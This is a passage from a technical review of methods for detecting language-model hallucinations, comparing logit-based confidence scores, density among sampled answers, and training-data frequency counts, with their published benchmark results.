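W contains all the weight vectors, b contains the biases, and P subtracts the average over the vocabulary. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse.

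If every bias is zero, all logits are equal at the origin, so μ* is simply the origin. This is the case for Llama 3.2 and, according to Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, for most state-of-the-art models. NCI then becomes

NCI(z) = highest logit / ‖z‖

These models also typically normalise the hidden state just before the final matrix, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. If all the factors were equal, every hidden state would have the same length, and NCI would give the same ranking as the highest logit alone.

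The highest logit can contain information that the probabilities lack, because the softmax function discards the logits' overall level. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, doesn't change the probabilities. For the same reason, though, training doesn't directly determine that level. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes another score based on logits, acknowledges a similar limitation.

### Distance to the nearest alternatives

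The other score, fDBD (fast decision boundary detector), measures how far the hidden state would have to move before the model preferred a different token. For an alternative token c, the distance is

D(z, c) = [(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + b_ĉ − b_c] / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The formula gives a lower bound on the distance, because c's logit might also have to exceed a third token's, but it is exact for the nearest alternative. Liu and colleagues compute the score by averaging D over the k most likely alternatives and dividing by ‖z − μ‖.

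Liu and Qin (2023) introduced the division in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. They found that in image classifiers, vectors further from the training mean tend to be further from the decision boundaries. Without the division, an unfamiliar image far from the mean could get as high a certainty score as a familiar image close to it.

To illustrate how the scores behave, suppose hidden states have two entries, there are no biases, and the vocabulary is A, B and C, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A is the most likely token for every hidden state in the table.

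| Hidden state | Probability of A | NCI | fDBD, B only | fDBD, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| (3, 2.8) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| (30, 10) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

At (3, 2.8), the model is almost equally likely to choose A or B, and every score falls. fDBD falls proportionally much less when the average includes C, which the model is very unlikely to choose. This is the reason to limit the number of alternatives. The point (30, 10) has the same NCI and fDBD scores as (3, 1), although it is ten times further from the origin.

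### Results on reasoning questions

Liu and colleagues first tested the scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B wrote out its reasoning and then chose a letter, and a response counted as a hallucination if the letter was wrong. The detector averaged its score over all the tokens in the response.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 |
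| NCI, mean of CommonsenseQA training data | 0.628 |
| NCI, analytical mean | 0.661 |
| fDBD, 1 alternative | 0.686 |
| fDBD, 1,000 alternatives | 0.692 |
| fDBD, all alternatives | 0.682 |

The origin worked better than a mean estimated from data, but that mean came from the CommonsenseQA training set, not the pretraining corpus. So the result doesn't show that the origin is close to the true training mean. The number of alternatives made little difference, even when only the most likely one was used.

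The next table adds two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8k and AQuA, and a second model. SelfCheckGPT samples three more answers and checks whether they contradict the original. For fDBD, the researchers used separate training questions to choose the number of alternatives.

| AUROC | Llama, CommonsenseQA | Llama, GSM8k | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CommonsenseQA | Qwen, GSM8k | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
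| Sequence probability | 0.616 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

In all six tests, fDBD beat the best of ten competing methods, by 0.01 to 0.045. It still beat all ten when it used every alternative, a setting that requires no tuning. It added only about 2% to the running time. However, none of the ten methods measures density, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance from a reference distribution would have done better or worse.

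On Qwen 3 32B, a larger model, fDBD again did better than perplexity on all three datasets (e.g. 0.806 against 0.769 on GSM8k), but NCI scored slightly lower than perplexity on GSM8k, at 0.758. With Llama, NCI scored 0.682 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, whose answers are only a few tokens long. One possible reason is that a short answer has few tokens to average, so one misleading token matters more.

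### Confidence rather than density

Distance to a decision boundary measures confidence, not density. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so with one alternative and μ at the origin,

fDBD(z) = log [p(ĉ) / p(c)] / (‖w_ĉ − w_c‖ × ‖z‖)

Apart from the scaling, the formula depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to its first and second choices. It doesn't measure how many training examples had hidden states near z.

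A hidden state can therefore be typical but close to a boundary. Many different words can follow "My favourite colour is", so a model trained on the phrase thousands of times may still not give any one word a high probability. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which density is supposed to exclude. A hidden state can also be unlike anything in training yet lie far inside the region of one token, where the model is confident.

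Confidence is often higher on familiar inputs, at least in image classifiers. Liu and Qin tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on four sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.942 for both fDBD and nearest-neighbour distance, compared with 0.870 for Mahalanobis distance. For language models, Liu, Hou and colleagues describe NCI as a confidence score and use it to change the model's answers by shifting the hidden states at some layers slightly in the direction that raises the score as the model writes each token. The accuracy of a small Llama model rose from 58.5% to 63.3% on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and from 34.2% to 36.2% on GSM8k. Raising confidence can therefore help a model reason, whether or not it moves the hidden states closer to the training data.

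### Density among answers to the same prompt

A density estimate needs a set of points, which a model can supply by answering the same prompt several times. These answers form the reference distribution, so an answer with low density is unlike the model's usual answers to that prompt. This requires no training data or labels, but the model has to generate extra answers.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, proposed an early version. They sample M different answers y₁ to y_M and score an answer y by its similarity to them, giving more weight to those the model considers likely:

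SD(y) = [p₁K(y, y₁) + … + p_M K(y, y_M)] / (p₁ + … + p_M)

Each p is the probability of a sampled answer, adjusted for length. The similarity K comes from a separate model that estimates the chance that two answers contradict each other, are unrelated, or mean the same thing:

K = 1 − P(contradiction) − ½ P(unrelated)

Suppose the model gives three answers with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two contradict each other, and the third is unrelated to both. The first answer scores 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and the second 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. The method rates the second answer as less reliable even if it is true.

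Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven models on four datasets, using ten sampled answers per question. Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 model-dataset combinations and averaged 0.774. A simpler score called Degree, which measures an answer's similarity to the others without using their probabilities, averaged 0.738, and semantic entropy averaged 0.622. The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because the test required a separate judgement of each distinct answer, while semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. Four sampled answers gave nearly the same performance in most cases.

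### Using only the text of the answers

The method in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers, not the token probabilities that semantic density requires, so it also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a text interface. It samples 20 answers, turns each into a vector with a separate embedding model, and uses PCA to reduce the vectors to 15 dimensions. Archetypal analysis then finds 16 extreme points, or archetypes, such that each answer is roughly a weighted average of them.

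The volume enclosed by the archetypes measures how varied the answers are and gives one score per question. The score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82 in 16 tests covering four models and four datasets. In eight of those tests, it did best of the four methods compared.

Phillips and colleagues also rank the individual answers to a question, treating an answer as more suspicious if it is isolated, far from the average of all 20, or dependent on archetypes that few other answers use. They measure isolation by the average squared distance to the five nearest answers,

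L(x) = (‖x − x₍₁₎‖² + … + ‖x − x₍₅₎‖²) / 5

which is large where answers are sparse. They then replaced the model's default answer with the least suspicious of the 20, using only questions for which the samples included both right and wrong answers. On medical questions from real patients, this lowered the share of wrong answers by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. On TriviaQA, the effect ranged from a reduction of 6.9 points to an increase of 0.5. Degree did about as well on both datasets, so most of the benefit probably came from agreement among the answers, not from the more elaborate geometry.

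### When density follows the majority

Correct answers don't always lie in the denser region. Phillips and colleagues examined questions for which the default answer was wrong but the 20 samples included at least one right and one wrong answer. They grouped the questions by the share of wrong samples and compared the positions of right and wrong answers.

| Share of samples that were wrong | More isolated from their neighbours | Further from the average |
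|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| 25% to 50% | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| 50% to 75% | Wrong answers, weak evidence | Right answers |
| Over 75% | Right answers | Right answers |

The right answers lay in denser regions when fewer than half the samples were wrong. When more than three quarters were wrong, the wrong answers lay in denser regions on all six measures the researchers tried. The statistical tests show the direction of these differences but not their size.

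A simplified case explains the reversal. Suppose all the right answers lie at one point and all the wrong ones at another, a distance d away. If a share q of the answers is wrong, the right answers are qd from the average and the wrong ones are (1 − q)d from it. The larger group is therefore closer to the average, so the wrong answers are closer when q is above one half.

Isolation reverses later because it depends on only five neighbours. A right answer has five identical neighbours if at least six of the 20 answers are right, so it starts to look isolated only when 15 or more are wrong. Both turning points fit the table. Real wrong answers also tend to differ from one another, which would explain why they look isolated even when they make up nearly half the samples.

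Density among samples therefore favours the answer the model generates most often, which is a poor guide when the model is usually wrong. When the default answer was wrong, a high proportion of the samples were usually wrong too, and in about half of these cases none was right.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats in its default answer and in all 15 samples. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 for these errors, compared with 0.882 for errors that varied between samples. The samples form a single cluster around the wrong answer, so a density computed from them can't detect these errors either. A probe trained on the model's hidden states still reached 0.792, so the hidden states contain information about these errors that the samples lack.

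Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent ones. A different model can help detect consistent errors, because models often don't share them. When Qwen 2.5 14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B process the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and trained a second probe on Qwen's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for detecting consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

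## Do facts that are rare in the training text produce more errors?

Language models are, on average, much less accurate about rarely mentioned facts than about common ones. However, counting how often the words of a question or answer appear in the training text is a poor way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

When developers publish the training text, researchers can count mentions of a fact instead of estimating distance from a sample. Counting is the most direct test of the density hypothesis because the result doesn't depend on the arrangement of the model's hidden states.

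### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. They used software to identify the people, places and other entities mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. A document counted as relevant to the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

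BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy followed the same pattern for smaller models and on a second set of questions.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text. Models given the right paragraph from Wikipedia showed the same pattern.

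Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect by retraining. They chose 100 questions at each level of frequency and deleted all the relevant documents, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining text and compared it with a model trained on the full corpus. The model trained on less text did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that originally had few. This is good evidence that relevant documents cause correct answers, although the experiment compares having many documents with having none, rather than with having few.

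The counts are noisy. When the researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained some useful information. Simpler counts, of documents mentioning only the question's entity or only the answer's, were worse. They no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. For example, a model may have read thousands of pages about a politician, none of which names her school.

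*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured the popularity of a question's subject by its Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, a model with 20 billion answered 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%.

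Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about who directed a film, but it was high regardless of popularity for questions about which country something is in. Models can often guess a country from a name, so they can answer some questions about rare facts correctly.

### Does the effect persist in larger models?

Models have since become much better at rare facts, but they still make more errors on them than on common ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each answer into separate claims and had another language model check these against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims the checker found support for, for the most and least popular subjects.

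| Model and evidence | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, subject's own page | 0.58 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.32 |
| GPT-5, subject's own page | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5, with search results added | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.59 |

Part of the gap may come from how the claims were checked. Rare subjects tend to have short Wikipedia pages, so true claims about them are more likely to lack support. Adding search results roughly halved GPT-5's gap, mostly because fewer claims about popular subjects passed. The checker read only five paragraphs per claim, so the extra pages may have displaced better evidence. Braslavski and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the river lengths in the answers with a database. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular,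 even though popular rivers are generally longer.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to average accuracy. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. At the most obscure level, the best models answered about 22% to 28% of questions correctly, partly by guessing. However, Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six models could answer them, so some of the drop in accuracy between levels is built into the test. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of model size than about the effect of rarity.

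A model may have learned a rare fact and still get it wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and asked it to supply the missing part. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage.

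| Gemini 3 Pro | Most popular fifth of pages | Least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 points for the rare ones, narrowing the gap to about 12 points. Rarity still predicts errors when the model reasons first, but mostly because rare facts are harder to retrieve. Whether a model retrieves a fact can also depend on how the question is worded, which a count of training documents doesn't measure. These facts all come from Wikipedia, though, and models may have stored equally obscure facts from other sources less reliably.

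### A lower bound from facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues derive a mathematical link between rare facts and errors. Their theorem uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If N is the number of training examples and S is the number of questions that appear once, then

sr = S / N

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 3 of the 10 birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear only once, the chance that the next birthday belongs to someone new is about 30%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, that suggests many others are missing from it. A model can't work out an unseen birthday from other birthdays, so it has to guess or decline to answer.

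The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The next term accounts for random variation in the training sample and shrinks as N grows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all answers it rates above 1/E and the total probability of those same answers in the training distribution.

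The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors, and the model faces questions from the same distribution.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these concern people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. If the other 80 million statements concern 5 million people, then 80% of the people are singletons, but the theorem uses the share of statements. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the bound is

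0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

With a δ of 0.01, at least 17% of the model's responses would be wrong. This lower bound depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, it would be less than 0.08 − δ.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N

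when every question has the same number of wrong answers. In the example this is about 0.20, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. Apart from the last term, the formula equals the singleton rate multiplied by the chance that a random guess is wrong. This is what one would expect from a model that remembers every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. The errors in such a model concern facts that never appeared, while its answers about singletons are all correct. The theorem therefore gives an average error rate, and doesn't imply that an answer about a fact seen once is likely to be false.

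The bound is also uninformative in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, E is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The bound also assumes that answers are random, which is false when a model can guess countries from names. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but later training can increase it, so Kalai and colleagues apply the bound only to base models, which have finished pretraining but have not been trained further to become assistants.

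### Searching 1.3 trillion tokens

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether counts from the training text can identify individual wrong answers. They used the three- and seven-billion-parameter RedPajama models, whose training text is public, and searched 1.3 trillion tokens of it, excluding books for copyright reasons.

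Reading that much text for every phrase would take too long, so they built a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In "the cat sat where the cat slept", the two positions that start with "the cat" are next to each other in the list. Because the list is sorted, a program can find the first and last entries that start with a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, then count the phrase from the positions of those two entries. For 1.3 trillion positions, each search takes about 40 steps.

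Zhang and colleagues counted sequences of one to five consecutive tokens (n-grams) for questions, and of one or two for answers. They also counted exact copies of the whole answer, and key phrases that GPT-4o picked out of each question.

The simplest score is the average count, but a single common phrase can dominate it. For example, one question asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The three-token sequence "Manifesto" appears about 1.6 million times in the corpus, while "21, 1848" appears 4,649 times. "Manifesto" accounts for 94% of the total count across the five sequences the paper lists for this question.

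The second score measures how predictable each token is from those just before it. It averages

log [(count of the n-gram + ε) / (count of its first n − 1 tokens + ε)]

where ε is 10⁻⁸. If a two-token phrase appears 1,000 times and a particular third token follows it 50 times, the result is log 0.05, or about −3. If the third token never follows, the result is about −25. But if the two-token phrase is also missing, the fraction is ε/ε and the result is 0, as though the third token were certain to follow. Completely unfamiliar wording can therefore get the best possible score. This may be one reason why five-token sequences did worse than three- and four-token ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the number of sequences missing from the corpus.

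### How well the counts detected errors

The models answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. Only CoQA supplies a passage to read. In the main test, an answer counted as a hallucination unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

Counts from the question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but had no measurable relationship with errors on CoQA. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted errors better than any count on all three datasets.

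On CoQA, an answer that appeared often in the corpus was more likely to be correct. This relationship was noticeably weaker when the researchers accepted answers that overlapped enough with the reference, rather than requiring an exact match. This may be because wordy answers are rare in the corpus and also fail an exact match, even when they are right.

More frequent answers were more often correct up to a certain frequency, and answers in this range tended to be real names. Very frequent answers were often wrong, and many were stock phrases or fragments the model had memorised. Mallen and colleagues saw a related problem in questions with few possible answers, where models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. A high count can therefore mean that the model gave a default answer. Falsehoods that are common in the training text are a separate problem.

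Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs for the larger model. Each decision tree makes at most three yes-or-no checks on the features.

| Features and classifier | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, single cut-off | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.697 ± 0.012 |
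| Log-probability, tree | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.712 ± 0.012 |
| With average counts, tree | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |
| With predictability scores, tree | 0.772 ± 0.025 | 0.552 ± 0.141 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 0.762 with a single cut-off to 0.781 with counts. More than half of this gain came from switching to a tree, and the remaining 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The versions with counts or predictability scores also used the question's log-probability as a feature, so even this small gain may not come from the counts.

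Counts probably help on NQ-Open, where log-probability alone was close to guessing. The reported gain is much larger there, but the accuracies suggest that the test sets probably had only 33 answers, so a single answer would change the result by three percentage points. Results varied less between runs in a second test, which required only partial overlap with the reference. In that test, adding average counts raised the tree's accuracy from 0.501 to 0.610.

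Some of this help came from catching a formatting error that had little to do with knowledge. Each prompt put several example questions, all starting with "Q:", before the real one, and the models sometimes wrote only "Q:" instead of an answer. One tree isolated 57 wrong outputs within a narrow range of two-token scores, and every example the paper prints from this group is "Q:". A simple formatting rule would catch these without searching any training data.

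### Why a strong average effect can be a weak detector

A model can be much less accurate on rare facts than on common ones and still get many rare facts right and many common facts wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions about rare facts with 25% accuracy and 100 about common facts with 55% accuracy, which is close to BLOOM's accuracy on questions with 10 and 10,000 relevant training documents. It would give 25 right answers about rare facts and 45 wrong answers about common ones.

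| Wrong answer about | Right answer about | Pairs | Credit for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Common fact | 4,125 | 4,125 |
| Common fact | Rare fact | 1,125 | 0 |
| Rare fact | Rare fact | 1,875 | 937.5 |
| Common fact | Common fact | 2,475 | 1,237.5 |

A detector based only on whether each fact is rare scores both facts in a pair equally if both are rare or neither is, and these ties earn half credit. Its AUROC is 6,300 / 9,600, or 0.66. Rarity more than doubles the odds of an error in this example, and the example leaves out facts of medium frequency, for which the difference in accuracy would be smaller.

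Mallen and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion. They found that the correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer ranged from roughly 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for GPT-3. If the logarithm of popularity followed a bell curve among both right and wrong answers, and the two groups were equally large, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.73.

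With enough data, a statistical test can detect a difference in averages even when the signal is far too weak to separate individual right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues compared the average predictability scores of questions answered correctly and incorrectly. A difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100,000, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

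The document counts in the study by Kandpal and colleagues also rely on information that a detector lacks. Counting pages that mention both Dante and Florence requires knowing that Florence is the correct answer. A detector has only the model's answer, which may be wrong. Counts based on the question alone avoid this problem, but they give every answer to that question the same score.

### Counting words instead of facts

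Exact n-gram counts also miss paraphrases. The sentence "Marx and Engels wrote the Manifesto" answers the question "which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto", but searching the corpus for the question's longer phrases wouldn't find it, because the two share almost no wording.

Much ordinary wording never appears in the corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences from the questions had a count of zero, including "asked king to send him". The key phrases from GPT-4o included some rewordings but covered only the question, and a model can learn a fact from sentences that share no phrase with the question.

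Looking for pairs of names is less sensitive to wording. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system checks how often the names in the question appear in the four-trillion-token training corpus of OLMo 2, another open model. If the names average fewer than 1,000 appearances, it retrieves pages from Wikipedia. After each sentence, it checks whether the names the sentence connects ever appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus. If they don't, it retrieves more text and has the model rewrite the sentence.

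The table gives the share of exact matches on questions that require combining several facts, for the model with seven billion parameters.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% |
| One retrieval for every question | 23.7% |
| Best method based on the model's internal signals | 25.3% |
| Name frequency only | 27.6% |
| Name pairs only | 30.2% |
| Both checks | 32.7% |

Checking pairs helped more than checking single names, which fits the earlier result that both entities need to appear in the same document. However, these figures measure the accuracy of the final answers, which also depends on the search queries and the rewriting. They don't show how often the system flagged wrong sentences or correct ones.

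The counts also helped for models with undisclosed training data. For Qwen 2.5 32B, using counts from OLMo's corpus as a substitute raised exact matches to 50.0%, compared with 35.9% for the best alternative. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the number of documents relevant to each question was similar across five corpora (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97).

Pair counts can still lead the system to flag true statements or accept false ones. If the training text always uses "NYC", it won't match an answer that uses "New York City", so the system may flag a true statement. The system can also accept the false claim that a film's lead actor directed it, because a page that lists the film's director and lead actor contains all the names in that claim.

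## How do density scores compare with simpler signals?

The basic density scores detect errors less well than the probability a model assigns to its own answer, and usually less well than the number of tokens in the answer. Two large comparisons ranked them near the bottom of the methods tested. Neither comparison included detectors that learn from labelled answers, such as supervised token distances or PCNET.

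### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distance (MD), relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and robust density estimation (RDE), on four datasets:

- RAGTruth has summaries, answers and descriptions based on a supplied text. A response counts as wrong if human annotators marked any part of it as contradicting that text or unsupported by it.
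- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long answers and grades them on how many of their claims Wikipedia supports.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented entities. The right response is to reject the false premise.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the last three. The responses came from Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which makes twelve pairs of dataset and model. For each pair, the researchers fitted the density scores to 1,000 training examples and tested them on about 2,000 others.

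MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve pairs, and RDE was among them in seven. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | Short answers | Long answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| RDE | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
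| Hybrid of MD and perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, along with a score that multiplies sequence probability by the disagreement among sampled answers. At each step, claim-conditioned probability takes the ten most likely tokens and uses a separate model to judge which agree in meaning with the chosen token and which contradict it. It divides the probability of the tokens that agree by the total probability of both groups, then multiplies these ratios over the whole answer. The product therefore falls when the model splits its probability between "won" and "lost", but not when it splits it between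 "film" and "movie".

Even the better scores were unreliable. Semantic density, which measures agreement among sampled answers, was one of the best scores for short answers but fell below 0.5 on RAGTruth and on invented entities.

### Why the density scores fell below chance

On three of the four datasets, wrong answers tended to lie closer to the reference data than right ones. On RAGTruth, MD had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of −0.48, far worse than random rejection.

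Reversing the ranking would turn 0.27 into 0.73, better than any other score's average on RAGTruth. However, the direction varies between models. On invented entities, MD had an AUROC of 0.18 with the smaller Llama model, 0.26 with Mistral and 0.60 with the larger Llama model. A developer would need labelled answers to know whether high or low scores indicate hallucination.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers needn't be atypical, because they come from the same model as the correct ones. They add that the results may depend on the training data, the background corpus, the layer and the dimensionality reduction method.

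Another possible cause is that the reference answers were mostly wrong. In all twelve pairs, most of the answers tested were wrong, from 57% for the larger Llama model on RAGTruth to 96% for the smaller one on invented entities, and the reference answers came from the same tasks, so presumably most of them were wrong too. A refusal to describe an invented entity would then be correct but unusual. This would explain why the larger Llama model was the exception, since it refused 17% of the time, compared with 6% for Mistral and 4% for the smaller Llama model. But it doesn't explain the results on short answers, where MD still scored about 0.5 even though 86% to 93% of the answers were wrong.

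The density scores were also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted them to fewer answers than the vectors have dimensions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this software's version of the scores than against density in general.

### What happened to the hybrid scores

The hybrid score averages the percentile ranks of perplexity and MD. It resembles the sum of ranks that Ren and colleagues used for summaries, but its ranks are based on the training answers. In almost every pair, its AUROC matched that of perplexity to two decimal places, so distance apparently contributed almost nothing to the ranking. For the larger Llama model on RAGTruth, for example, MD had an AUROC of 0.23, while perplexity and the hybrid both had 0.35. Replacing MD with RMD in the hybrid gave nearly the same results.

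The shortage of reference answers probably explains this too. Suppose the reference set is two points in a plane. Each is exactly one standard deviation from their mean, and the data have no variance perpendicular to the line through them. A third point off that line therefore has a very large distance, even with the usual small constant added to the variance.

1,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions all lie at the same Mahalanobis distance (MD) from their own mean, and almost any new vector lies much further out. Every test answer would then have an MD percentile of about 100, and the hybrid would rank answers by perplexity alone. If so, these results can't show whether adding a well-estimated distance to perplexity helps.

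### An earlier benchmark

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) found that most density-based methods did poorly on every task. They tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, without instruction tuning, on seven datasets of questions, translations and summaries, and fitted the density scores to 1,000 training examples per dataset. When Vazhentsev and colleagues later introduced their supervised token distances, they also wrote that density-based methods "have not been very successful with generative LLMs".

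The exception was a hybrid of MD and a probability-based score, which did well on all the question-answering datasets. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it was the best method for Stable LM by a substantial margin. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found whole-answer distances useful only on GSM8k. Agnimo and colleagues did not test mathematics, so they may have missed the one setting where these distances help.

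The hybrid looks weaker when the results are grouped by answer length. The table gives the PRR for both models and all seven datasets combined, with length in characters. Degree measures how similar sampled answers are to one another.

| Score | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–24 | 25–85 | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
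| RMD | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| RDE | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hybrid | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Degree | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

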